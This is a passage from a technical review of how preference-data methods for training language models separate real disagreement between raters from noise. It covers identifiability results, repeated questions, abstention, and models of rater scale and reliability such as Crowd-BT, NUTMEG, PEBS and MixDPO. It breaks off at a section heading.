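| Population | $\tau$ | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Three quarters choose A with probability 0.9, one quarter with probability 0.1 | 0.48 | 42% | 18% |
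| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.84 | 42% | 0% |

In the middle row, raters' average scores are 0.8 and −0.8. Both square to 0.64, and subtracting $\mu^2 = 0.16$ gives $\tau = 0.48$.

If all raters waver between A and B in the same way, no minority has a different preference, and more data would only improve the estimate of the shared one. But if 30% of raters always choose B, a model trained to produce A will fail those raters every time.

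### What forced choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but leave $\tau$ and $\alpha$ free to take any values in the region

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

The bounds hold because a rater can lean towards a response only as often as they have a preference, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging over raters gives $|\mu| \le 1-\alpha$, which is the first bound. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $m^2$ is at most $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$ is also at most $1-\alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the second bound.

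Every point in the region corresponds to some possible population. If all raters are identical, $\tau$ is zero. If every rater either always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, $\tau$ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

When A wins 70% of the time, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.6, and $\tau$ can be anything up to $0.84 - \alpha$. At one corner of this region, 40% of raters always prefer A, 60% have no preference and choose A half the time, and nobody prefers B. The first group then contributes 40 points of A's 70%, and the second contributes 30. The region shrinks to a single point only if the vote is unanimous.

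The earlier example of opposed raters who cancel out relied on a logit model, but this theorem assumes nothing about rewards or the shape of errors. It also implies that if two populations give the same anonymous choices, any statistical test based on those choices must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. A developer with only such data can't reliably decide whether to average out the disagreement or personalise the model.

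### What repeated questions identify

Suppose some raters answer the same question twice. For two answers scored +1 or −1, the probability that they differ is half of one minus their average product. Answers from two different raters are independent, so their average product is $\mu^2$. Two answers from one rater are independent only once that rater's type is known, so their average product is $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$. Therefore

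$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D$ is the probability that the two answers differ. In the table, the gaps are 0, 0.24 and 0.42, exactly half of each $\tau$. Raters who disagree with themselves as often as with each other provide no evidence of lasting differences.

Equivalently, $\tau$ is the covariance between a rater's two answers to the same question. The same correlation can be used to find groups in linked data, but here no features are needed to relate the answers because the question is identical. Shirali and colleagues' trained model estimates $\tau/4$ indirectly, whereas actually asking raters the same question twice measures $\tau$ directly.

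Asking each rater the same question twice doesn't identify $\alpha$. Suppose three quarters of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the rest choose it with probability 0.1. A population in which 52% always prefer A, 12% always prefer B and 36% have no preference would produce the same distribution of answer pairs. In both populations, A wins 70% of the time and raters contradict themselves 18% of the time, but the minority that prefers B is 25% of raters in the first and 12% in the second.

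A positive $\tau$ doesn't mean that anyone prefers B. At the corner of the region where 40% of raters always choose A and everyone else chooses between A and B with equal probability, $\tau$ is 0.24. It is also positive if all raters prefer A but some choose it more consistently than others.

### What an abstention option identifies

If raters can abstain, the share who do gives $\alpha$, and the difference between the shares choosing A and B gives $\mu$, but $\tau$ remains undetermined. Nobody in the table's three populations would abstain, so an abstention option alone couldn't distinguish them. Repeats and abstention together determine $\alpha$, $\mu$ and $\tau$.

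When raters can abstain on both occasions, researchers can also tell whether some people are habitually more inclined to abstain, and whether those people lean towards a particular response. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would split $\alpha$ into two parts, which a single abstention button merges.

Abstention also matters because people without a preference may not choose each response equally often. Suppose 70% of raters have no preference and always click the first response, A, while the other 30% all prefer B. A wins 70% of the votes, although everyone who has a preference prefers B. Repeating the question in the same order would increase the error, because the raters who always click first would answer consistently and look like firm supporters of A. The estimated $\tau$ would be 0.84, but the true value is 0.21. Randomising the order each time removes this particular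 bias, because clicking first then favours A and B equally.

### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues test their results on 360 simulated questions, where the correct response to disagreement depends on whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceed 0.15:

| Correct response | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average out the noise | 0.02 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 | 120 |
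| Ask raters for more information | 0.02 | 0.35 | 120 |

All three types of question use the same 120 values of $\mu$, so anonymous choices give no information about a question's type. Every question receives 512 anonymous choices, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. In the reported results, only repeats and abstention together reliably lead to the correct response for all three types.

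Part of this result follows from the design. The rule for anonymous choices always outputs "average", so it is right for exactly a third of the questions. The rule for repeats never outputs "ask for more information", and the rule for abstention never outputs "personalise", so neither can be right more than two thirds of the time. The combined rule's accuracy with few repeats is more informative, and a calculation suggests the rule still makes a fair number of mistakes. For an evenly split question with $\tau = 0.02$, the estimate would exceed 0.15 about 25% of the time with 16 repeat pairs and 16% of the time with 64.

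The paper also gives numbers of answers that are guaranteed to be enough. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any question's true $\tau$ or $\alpha$ and its threshold, $Q$ the number of questions and $\delta$ the allowed probability of any mistake. The number of repeat pairs per question should be at least

$$n_R = \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\,\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}.$$

In the simulation, $\Gamma = 0.15 - 0.02 = 0.13$. For a 5% chance of error on one question, the formula gives about 9,065 repeat pairs, compared with at most 64 in the simulation. The guarantee also requires about 36,000 anonymous choices and 570 answers with abstention allowed. Getting all 360 questions right at once would take about 20,000 repeat pairs per question.

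These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary, because the proof uses worst-case bounds. In the evenly split example, about 160 repeat pairs would bring the chance of mistaking noise for persistent disagreement below 5%. Asking 160 people the same question twice still isn't practical for thousands of questions, so researchers have to pool data across questions.

### Pooling across questions

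The simplest way to pool data across questions doesn't require a model of preferences. One rater answers each question twice and a second rater answers it once. We then compare how often the first rater's two answers differ with how often the two raters disagree. Twice the gap between these rates estimates the average $\tau$. If every question resembled the middle row of the table, about 25 questions with three judgments each would put the gap two standard errors above zero. A small study can therefore show that raters differ persistently on average, but not which questions divide them or which raters agree with each other.

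A finite mixture logit can answer those questions because it assumes more. If component $k$ has share $\pi_k$ and chooses A with probability $p_k$, the fitted model implies

$$\tau = 4\left[\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k\Big)^2\right]$$

for any question, including one that nobody has answered twice. With shares of 75% and 25% and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.48 again.

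This estimate depends on the mixture model's usual assumptions that groups are stable, answers within a group are independent, and choices follow a logistic model based on shared features. The model also doesn't represent a missing preference separately, so it treats a rater who doesn't care the same as one who finds two responses equally good.

If these assumptions fail, the mixture can count persistent disagreement as error. Suppose its two components represent groups of raters who differ in how much they like long answers, and the raters compare two jokes of the same length. Joke A is the constant choice of 70% of raters and joke B of the other 30%, but taste in jokes is unrelated to taste in length. Both components then predict that A is chosen 70% of the time, and the mixture gives $\tau = 0$ when the true value is 0.84.

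A few repeated questions would reveal this mistake. The mixture predicts that raters will contradict themselves 42% of the time on the jokes, but they never do. Developers could therefore check a mixture with a few repeats, even if they can't collect enough to estimate $\tau$ for each question. If raters repeat their answers more often than the fitted components predict, the components are probably missing some lasting difference.

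### How often raters agree with themselves

Direct evidence on language model data is scarce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the judgments used to train language models often don't reflect genuine preferences. They note that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in widely used datasets, so they looked for near-repeats in two datasets that record ratings on a 100-point scale instead of choices between responses.

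The paper reports 683 cases in PRISM in which one rater judged two very similar items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683, which is hard to reconcile with that count. If the other 547 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the 136 would have to differ by at least 58 points on average.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 100 raters' answers on seven pairs of similar prompts. A rater's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of 673 comparisons. Some of these differences were expected, because four of the pairs contained one prompt that was more harmful than the other. The prompts in the other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Of the 281 comparisons on those pairs, 29% differed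 by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

PRISM also contains some exact repeats. One rater scored the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 exact repeats, selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Calculating how often raters agree with themselves would also require the number of exact repeats they rated consistently.

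None of these figures measures how often a rater would repeat a choice between two responses. Pairwise choices might be more consistent than ratings, since a rater in a generous mood who gives both responses 20 extra points still ranks them in the same order. But they might be less consistent if the two responses are close in quality.

A self-agreement rate alone wouldn't be enough to calculate $\tau$ either. Suppose raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time. If two different raters agree on the same questions 65% of the time, the average $\tau$ is 0.30. If they also agree 80% of the time, the average $\tau$ is zero. A useful study would need to measure both rates on the same questions.

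### When stable answers don't reflect values

The repeat method assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their type is known. Raters who remember their first answer may simply give it again. If a share $\rho$ of second answers are copies of the first, the estimate becomes

$$\tau + \rho\,(1 - \mu^2 - \tau).$$

Suppose everyone chooses A with probability 0.7, so the true $\tau$ is zero. If raters copy 57% of their earlier answers, the estimate is 0.48, the same as for the population with a real minority of one quarter. Saravanan and colleagues' experiments are all simulations that satisfy the independence assumption, so they don't show how large this effect is in practice.

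Waiting longer before repeating a question, and mixing it in with others, should make raters less likely to copy their first answer. But a longer gap also gives them time to change their minds, which the method treats as random error. Over a short gap, a passing mood can affect both answers and look like a lasting difference. Which differences count as lasting therefore depends on the length of the gap.

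Even a stable difference between raters may not be a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each answered consistently, repeating the questions would show lasting disagreement, even though the raters might agree if the instructions were clearer. A developer who personalised the model to fit their answers would be treating a badly worded question as a difference between people. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether populations interpret the same question differently.

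Repeating a question word for word can also hide the influence of its wording. The rater who scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0 might have given the same scores if shown them again. Two raters who react differently to technical language could then seem to disagree about safety. Asking the question again in different words would help separate a rater's view of the content from their reaction to the phrasing.

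### When unstable answers aren't just error

People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that the same people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated over time. The distribution of answers can also change a lot when researchers add a "don't know" option to a survey.

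Non-attitudes fit the definition of $\alpha$, but an abstention button will undercount them if raters would rather guess than admit they have no view. It could also overcount them if raters use it to avoid the effort of a difficult comparison. The share who abstain on a given form may therefore differ from the share without a preference.

Other answers reflect preferences that people construct on the spot. In PRISM, one rater scored a neutral response to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater may have seen the response as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions could be sincere, but the repeat method would count the difference as random error.

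Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 inconsistent repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They classify partly by content, calling an inconsistency a non-attitude when the text gives no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

Discarding inconsistent raters can change the conclusions drawn from the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise. A ceiling effect might explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.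 Even so, filtering out inconsistent raters also removed many of the people with more permissive views.

A rater may also be inconsistent because their own values conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities, which may favour different options. They add up the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and similar, the person is conflicted, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers.

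The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the total evidence on each side, so it gives a 50% choice probability whether both totals are 0.01 or both are 0.45. It treats any indecision as noise. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of their own model, in which indifference and conflict have no separate effect on behaviour.

They also looked for signs of indecision in interviews with 20 people who had talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found at least one sign, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was difficult, in 18 of the interviews, and signs on at least two of the three choices in 8. Hedging can also come from careful thought, and choosing between patients is probably harder than choosing between two chatbot answers, so these figures don't show how common inner conflict is among people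 who rate chatbot answers.

In the $\mu$, $\tau$, $\alpha$ model, a person's inner conflict can add to $\alpha$ or $\tau$, depending on how they resolve it. Someone who picks at random adds to $\alpha$, which by definition includes answers from people who can't compare the options. Someone who always puts family first adds to $\tau$ if others resolve the same conflict differently, even if everyone feels torn. Repeating the same question can measure how consistently people choose, but not how torn they are.

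Some apparent inconsistency may come from values that a single comparison can't express. Flanigan and Si give the example of a person who mostly wants two people to receive equal shares over two decisions, but slightly favours one of them, a family member. When asked about one decision alone, the person has no egalitarian reason to prefer either recipient, because the fair choice depends on the other decision, so only the slight preference for family affects the answers. A model that fits those answers perfectly would give everything to the family member, which is nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

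Letting people report indecision addresses part of the problem. Flanigan and Si simulated algorithms that choose questions to learn a person's priorities among five known features. When simulated people resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the algorithm's assumptions, accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others. Letting them report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single option covered both indifference and conflict. But these simulated people reported indecision in the way the model assumed, and real raters might not.

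## Raters who differ in consistency rather than in values

Two raters can want the same things from a language model but choose different responses because one reads carefully and the other skims. A finite mixture logit tends to put such raters in different components. To find out whether components differ in values or only in consistency, a researcher has to examine their reward functions, and even those leave some questions open.

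### Only the product of scale and reward is identifiable

Suppose all raters share a reward function $r$, but rater $i$ has a personal scale $s_i$:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(s_i\,[\,r(a) - r(b)\,]\big).$$

Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices determine only the product of the scale and the weights behind the rewards. Doubling the scale and halving the rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set the scale to 1, which assigns the whole product to the rewards.

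A careful rater might have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for responses A, B and C, while a hasty rater has rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both rank A first and C last.

| Rater | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Hasty | 62% | 62% | 73% |

A hasty rater may care a quarter as much about the differences between the responses as a careful one, or may care just as much and make errors four times as large. Random utility theory gives the same choice probabilities in both cases, since they depend on the ratio of preference strength to error size. Repeating the questions wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because how often a rater's choice changes depends on the same ratio.

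We can fit two components to a population with equal numbers of both kinds of rater. A rater who picks the better response in nine out of ten comparisons like A against B then belongs to the careful component with probability 88%, and one who does so in six out of ten with probability 7%. The mixture sorts raters quite well by consistency, but a researcher who looked only at the memberships could easily report, wrongly, that the two groups have different values.

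### Comparing the direction of the components' rewards

The remedy is to compare the direction of the components' rewards as well as their size. The researcher scores the same responses with both components and subtracts each component's average reward for each prompt, since only differences within a prompt matter. The cosine between the two sets of rewards is then

$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{\sum_y r_1(y)\, r_2(y)}{\sqrt{\sum_y r_1(y)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_y r_2(y)^2}},$$

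and the ratio of the square roots gives their relative size. Suppose component 1 has the careful rater's rewards of 2, 0 and −2.

| Component 2's rewards | Cosine | Relative size | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | Same priorities, less consistent |
| 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | 0 | Random clicking |
| −2, 0, 2 | −1 | 1 | Opposite priorities |
| 0, 2, −2 | 0.5 | 1 | Different priorities |

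Comparing components by their rewards is safer than comparing them by their weights. If a reward model has features for length in words and length in characters, two components can put their weight on different features and still score every response almost identically.

Each of these readings can be wrong. Small rewards may come from gaps in the features. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale differences as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model relative to factors inside it. Suppose the features measure only accuracy, and a rater values accuracy as much as everyone else but cares even more about tone. Accuracy gives the more accurate response a reward lead of 2, and tone raises or lowers that lead by 5, equally often. This rater picks the more accurate response 52% of the time and so looks like a random clicker.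 Repeating the questions would reveal the mistake, because the rater would give the same answer 95% of the time.

A flat component can also mean that the mixture has too few components. If two small groups want opposite things, the model may merge them into one component, where their rewards cancel out. Reversed rewards may come from raters who misread the form and marked the worse response, rather than from raters with opposite values.

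Rotated rewards are the hardest to interpret. If two components have the same true rewards, but each estimate contains independent errors as large as the rewards, the cosine between the estimates will be about 0.5, as in the last row of the table. One check is to split a component's raters at random, refit the rewards on each half and compute the cosine between the two sets of rewards. If the halves differ as much as the two components do, the rotation is weak evidence of different priorities.

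Lapses of attention can also change the relative sizes of estimated reward gaps. Suppose raters share reward gaps of 1 between A and B and 4 between B and C, but some of them click at random half the time. Fitting each pair separately gives these raters gaps of 0.47 and 1.05. The second gap is now only 2.2 times the first instead of 4 times, so the raters seem to care relatively less about what separates B from C. Consistency may also vary by topic, as Liu and colleagues note. A doctor who judges medical answers consistently and programming answers almost at random will seem to have different priorities from a programmer who does the reverse, even if both care only about correctness.

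### The debate over scale in choice modelling

Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have argued about this problem since at least the 1990s. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for the easier case, where the groups are known in advance. The researcher fits the two groups separately, then fits them jointly with one group's weights restricted to be a constant multiple of the other's. If the restriction barely worsens the fit, the groups differ only in scale. With $d$ features, the separate fits have $2d$ weights and the joint fit has $d+1$ parameters, so the restriction removes $d-1$. Davis, Burton and Kragt list characteristics of the person and of the choice task as possible sources of such differences in error.

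The harder case is scale that varies across people for unknown reasons. The generalized multinomial logit, which Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, put into practice, gives person $i$ the following weight on feature $l$:

$$\beta_{il} = s_i\,\mu_l + \big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s_i\big]\,\nu_{il}.$$

Here $\mu_l$ is the average weight, $\nu_{il}$ is the person's departure from it, and $s_i$ is a positive random scale with a mean of 1. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scale also multiplies the departures. With $\gamma = 0$, the scale fully multiplies both the average weight and the departures. Many researchers took a good fit as evidence that they had separated differences in scale from differences in taste.

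Hess and Rose argue that they hadn't. A random scale makes all of a person's weights larger or smaller together, so it creates a correlation between weights, but tastes can be correlated for other reasons. Raters who value accuracy may also value citations. If each weight is the product of a scale $s$ and a taste $b_l$, with $s$ independent of the tastes and everything positive, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\log \beta_1, \log \beta_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\log s) + \operatorname{Cov}(\log b_1, \log b_2),$$

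and choices can reveal only the sum.

For their demonstration, they fitted each distribution of weights, with and without a random scale, to 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes. The routes differed in travel time and cost. A higher log-likelihood, closer to zero, means a better fit.

| Distribution of the two weights | Without random scale | With random scale | Gain |
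|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Correlated normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Correlated lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The gain of 306.7 for one extra parameter could come from a more flexible distribution rather than from people differing in scale, because a lognormal scale times a normal weight is more flexible than the normal alone. In the last row, the weight is also lognormal. A lognormal times a lognormal is still lognormal, so the random scale adds no flexibility there, and its advantage disappears. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference of 2.8 to simulation error. They say that Fiebig and colleagues concede that extra flexibility is a possible interpretation of their model, but Hess and Rose argue that it is the only correct one.

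Allowing people to differ only in scale can also distort estimates of the priorities they are assumed to share. In the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour's travel time was 37.91 kroner when the model gave everyone the same weights, and 8.65 kroner when it allowed people to differ only in scale.

The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is still useful, because the scale cancels and leaves $b_1/b_2$. If the ratio varies between people, they trade the features off differently, which a difference in scale alone can't produce. Raters' choices can therefore provide evidence that priorities differ, but they can't show how much of the remaining variation, in the overall size of the weights, comes from strength of feeling and how much from error.

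Hess and Rose suggest explaining scale with other information, such as respondents' measured characteristics or a separate measure of their engagement with the survey. For AI preference data, attention checks might serve this purpose. Hess and Train warn, however, that a characteristic can appear to affect scale because it is correlated with differences in taste. For example, if older raters value brevity less than younger ones, a model that lets age affect only the scale may make older raters look less consistent.

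### Scale-adjusted latent classes

Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed a version for finite mixtures in 2005, the scale-adjusted latent class model. It places each rater in one of $K$ preference classes and one of $G$ scale classes. If $\pi_{kg}$ is the share of raters in preference class $k$ and scale class $g$, a rater's record has probability

$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \pi_{kg} \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(s_g\,[\,r_k(x_{ij},y_{w,ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y_{l,ij})\,]\big), \qquad s_1 = 1.$$

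A model with one preference class and two scale classes describes the careful and hasty raters exactly, so a researcher would count one set of values instead of two.

Hess and Train object to the claim that the scale-adjusted model separates scale from preference. An ordinary mixture already allows its components to differ in scale, and one with $KG$ components includes the scale-adjusted model as a special case. The scale-adjusted model will probably fit better than an ordinary mixture with $K$ components, but perhaps only because it has more components. Its estimated scales also absorb any other correlation between weights within a class.

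A fairer comparison is with the ordinary mixture with $KG$ components, because it tests whether the components are proportional. With 20 features and two classes of each kind, the scale-adjusted model has 44 parameters and the four-component mixture has 83. For 1,000 raters, the larger model would have the better BIC only if its log-likelihood were at least 135 higher. Otherwise, two sets of priorities, each held by more and less consistent raters, are an adequate description, though this wouldn't explain why some raters are less consistent.

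Setting one of the scales to zero creates a class of raters who click at random. Their choices don't depend on the rewards the model assigns them, so how many of them would have belonged to each preference class if they had paid attention can't be estimated from the data.

### Error rates measured against one correct answer

A different tradition gives each rater explicit error parameters. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced its standard model in 1979 to combine conflicting records from clinicians. In a finite mixture, the hidden classes contain raters. In the Dawid–Skene model, they contain questions: each question has an unknown correct answer $t$, and rater $i$ gives answer $a$ with probability $e_i(a \mid t)$. The probability of all the answers to one question is

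$$\sum_t q_t \prod_i e_i(a_i \mid t),$$

where $q_t$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is $t$. EM alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the raters' error rates. The method needs identifiers and several raters per question, but no answer key, because agreement among raters takes its place.

A model that infers one correct answer per question counts every departure from that answer as error. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one group and 30% to another, the groups disagree on 40% of questions, and everyone gives their own group's answer 90% of the time. With enough raters per question, the inferred answers will be the majority's. Members of the minority will appear to be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random, even though they are as reliable as everyone else.

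Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, applies the same idea to Bradley–Terry rewards. Rater $i$ follows the shared ranking with probability $\eta_i$ and otherwise answers as if it were reversed:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \eta_i\,\sigma(t) + (1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(-t), \qquad t = r(a) - r(b).$$

In Crowd-BT, a reliable rater has $\eta_i$ near 1 and a random clicker has 0.5. Even the easiest comparison has an error rate of $1-\eta_i$, whereas a rater with a low scale still gets easy comparisons right. Suppose a rater shares the careful rater's rewards and picks A over B 62% of the time. Crowd-BT then predicts that they will pick A over C 66% of the time, while a low scale predicts 73%. Comparisons that range from close to obvious can therefore help distinguish lapses from general imprecision.

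A consistent dissenter has $\eta_i$ near zero. Crowd-BT then treats that rater's choices as evidence for the opposite ranking, so people who reject the majority's values strengthen the estimate of those values. Reversing all the rewards and replacing every $\eta_i$ with $1-\eta_i$ gives the same probabilities, so the formula can't determine whose ranking is right, and the researcher has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

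Liu and colleagues describe several recent language-model methods that instead give each rater a scale, as in the formula at the start of this section. Some also use the estimated scales to decide which raters to ask next. If the scale partly measures agreement with the pooled reward, a developer who sends more questions to "reliable" raters will collect fewer answers from people with minority views.

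### Allowing a correct answer for each subpopulation

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each question has one correct answer per subpopulation of raters, rather than one for everyone. Rater $i$ gives their subpopulation's answer with probability $\theta_i$, which measures the rater's competence. Otherwise the rater "spams", drawing an answer from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the question. The model therefore treats disagreement between subpopulations as real and disagreement within one as noise.

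The researcher must know each rater's subpopulation beforehand. Ivey and colleagues suggest that clusters based on raters' behaviour could replace demographic labels, but they haven't tested this. Such clusters would also make their members look more consistent than they are.

The simulation had 150 raters, with 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and other standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one correct answer per item. Raising the share of spam from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by 4.22% on average. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement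 when the groups disagreed on very few items, which matters when using it to test whether groups disagree at all.

Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. When the groups disagreed on 20% of items, copying the majority's correct answers would have scored about 80%. NUTMEG recovered a 30% minority's answers with 92% accuracy from five labels per item, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15. This is partly because, with five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of items receive no label from a 10% minority.

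On real politeness ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each demographic group's answers better than classifiers trained on raw or conventionally combined labels. On offensiveness ratings, the classifiers did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues take this to mean that views on offensiveness don't vary systematically between the groups. Raters might still form groups that cut across demographic lines, and NUTMEG would treat their disagreement as spam. It would also treat hesitation between two close responses as spam, because it doesn't measure how far apart responses are.

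### Adjusting for how each rater uses the scale

Raters who score responses from 0 to 100, as in PRISM, don't all use the numbers in the same way. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes a trained reward model and fits a straight line for each rater:

$$\text{score}_i(x,y) = c_i + s_i\, r(x,y) + \text{error}.$$

The offset $c_i$ reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope $s_i$ how strongly their scores respond to the shared reward. Because a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, PEBS moves each estimate towards the population average:

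$$s_i^{\text{new}} = \omega_i\, s_i^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_i)\,\bar s, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{B}{B + W_i},$$

where $B$ is the variance of true slopes between raters and $W_i$ is the sampling variance of rater $i$'s own estimate. It adjusts the offsets in the same way. If 10 ratings make $W_i$ equal to $B$, the rater's own estimate gets half the weight, and 40 comparable ratings would raise that to 80%. The method needs rater identifiers and at least five ratings per person. With three, it did worse than one line for everyone.

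For 1,394 raters in PRISM, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a held-out score by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Nearly all of this came from the offsets, since adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46% and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. A rater's offset, or generosity, cancels when the rater compares two responses, so most of what PEBS corrects does not affect pairwise choices.

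The slopes matter a little more for predicted probabilities. Raj reports that the average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of raters. But a positive slope can't change which response scores higher, so the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. On MultiPref, which contains ordered preference judgments, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement in score prediction, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

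PEBS treats any departure from the line as error, so a rater with different priorities gets a shallow slope and a large error term. Only one PRISM rater had a negative slope after the adjustment, but this is weak evidence of shared values. The adjustment pulls slopes towards a positive average, and raters with quite different priorities can still tend to give higher scores to responses that the shared model scores highly.

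### A distribution of preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use neither identifiers nor known groups. They keep one shared reward and let the strength of preference vary at random from comparison to comparison, so that

$$P(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(s\,[\,r(a) - r(b)\,]\big)\big], \qquad s > 0.$$

The strength $s$ follows a lognormal or gamma distribution, which is estimated together with the language model during training. Imai and colleagues say this represents disagreement about how strongly to respond to a shared notion of quality, not about what quality is. The researcher has to assume that raters share a reward and that the distribution has a particular shape. Choices against the shared ranking then count as the result of weak preferences or chance.

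The MixDPO paper measured how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before preference training. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, standard DPO won 51.1% of the time, the lognormal version of MixDPO 59.6% and the gamma version 62.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the gains were about three points and not statistically significant. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the lognormal version raised the win rate by about two points, but the gamma version lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2% with Pythia and from 71.6% to 54.9% with Llama. These losses conflict with the paper's claim that MixDPO improves results for subgroups without reducing overall performance.

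Imai and colleagues also propose the variance of the strength $s$ as a measure of how much preferences differ in a dataset. This variance was lower for the Anthropic data than for PRISM. But only the product of strength and reward affects choices, so doubling all the rewards and halving all the strengths divides the variance by four without changing any prediction. The average strength was also lower for the Anthropic data, as it would be if the rewards there were larger. Dividing the standard deviation of $s$ by its mean would give a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

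Even a corrected measure couldn't show that raters agree on what is better, because anonymous pairwise choices can't distinguish a minority with opposite preferences from raters who click at random. With MixDPO, either would appear as variation in preference strength.

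## Recovery tests on data with known groups

In a recovery test, researchers fit a mixture to data whose groups they know, without giving the method the group labels, and then check what it found. The groups in the published tests are simulated people, artificial personalities or scoring criteria. The tests also differ in whether the method could link several choices to one rater and in what the researchers counted as success.

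| Known groups | Source | Data from each rater | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries | Chidambaram and colleagues | 32 linked choices | Accuracy of the best component for each country |
| Three personalities | Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice | Accuracy of the best component for each personality |
| Four criteria | Li and colleagues | Separate rankings of four responses | Share of rankings put in the right group |
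| Twelve profiles | Li and colleagues | Separate pairwise choices | Share of choices put in the right group |
| Fourteen criteria | Shen and colleagues | Separate pairwise choices | Accuracy of the best component for each criterion |

### Simulated raters from four countries

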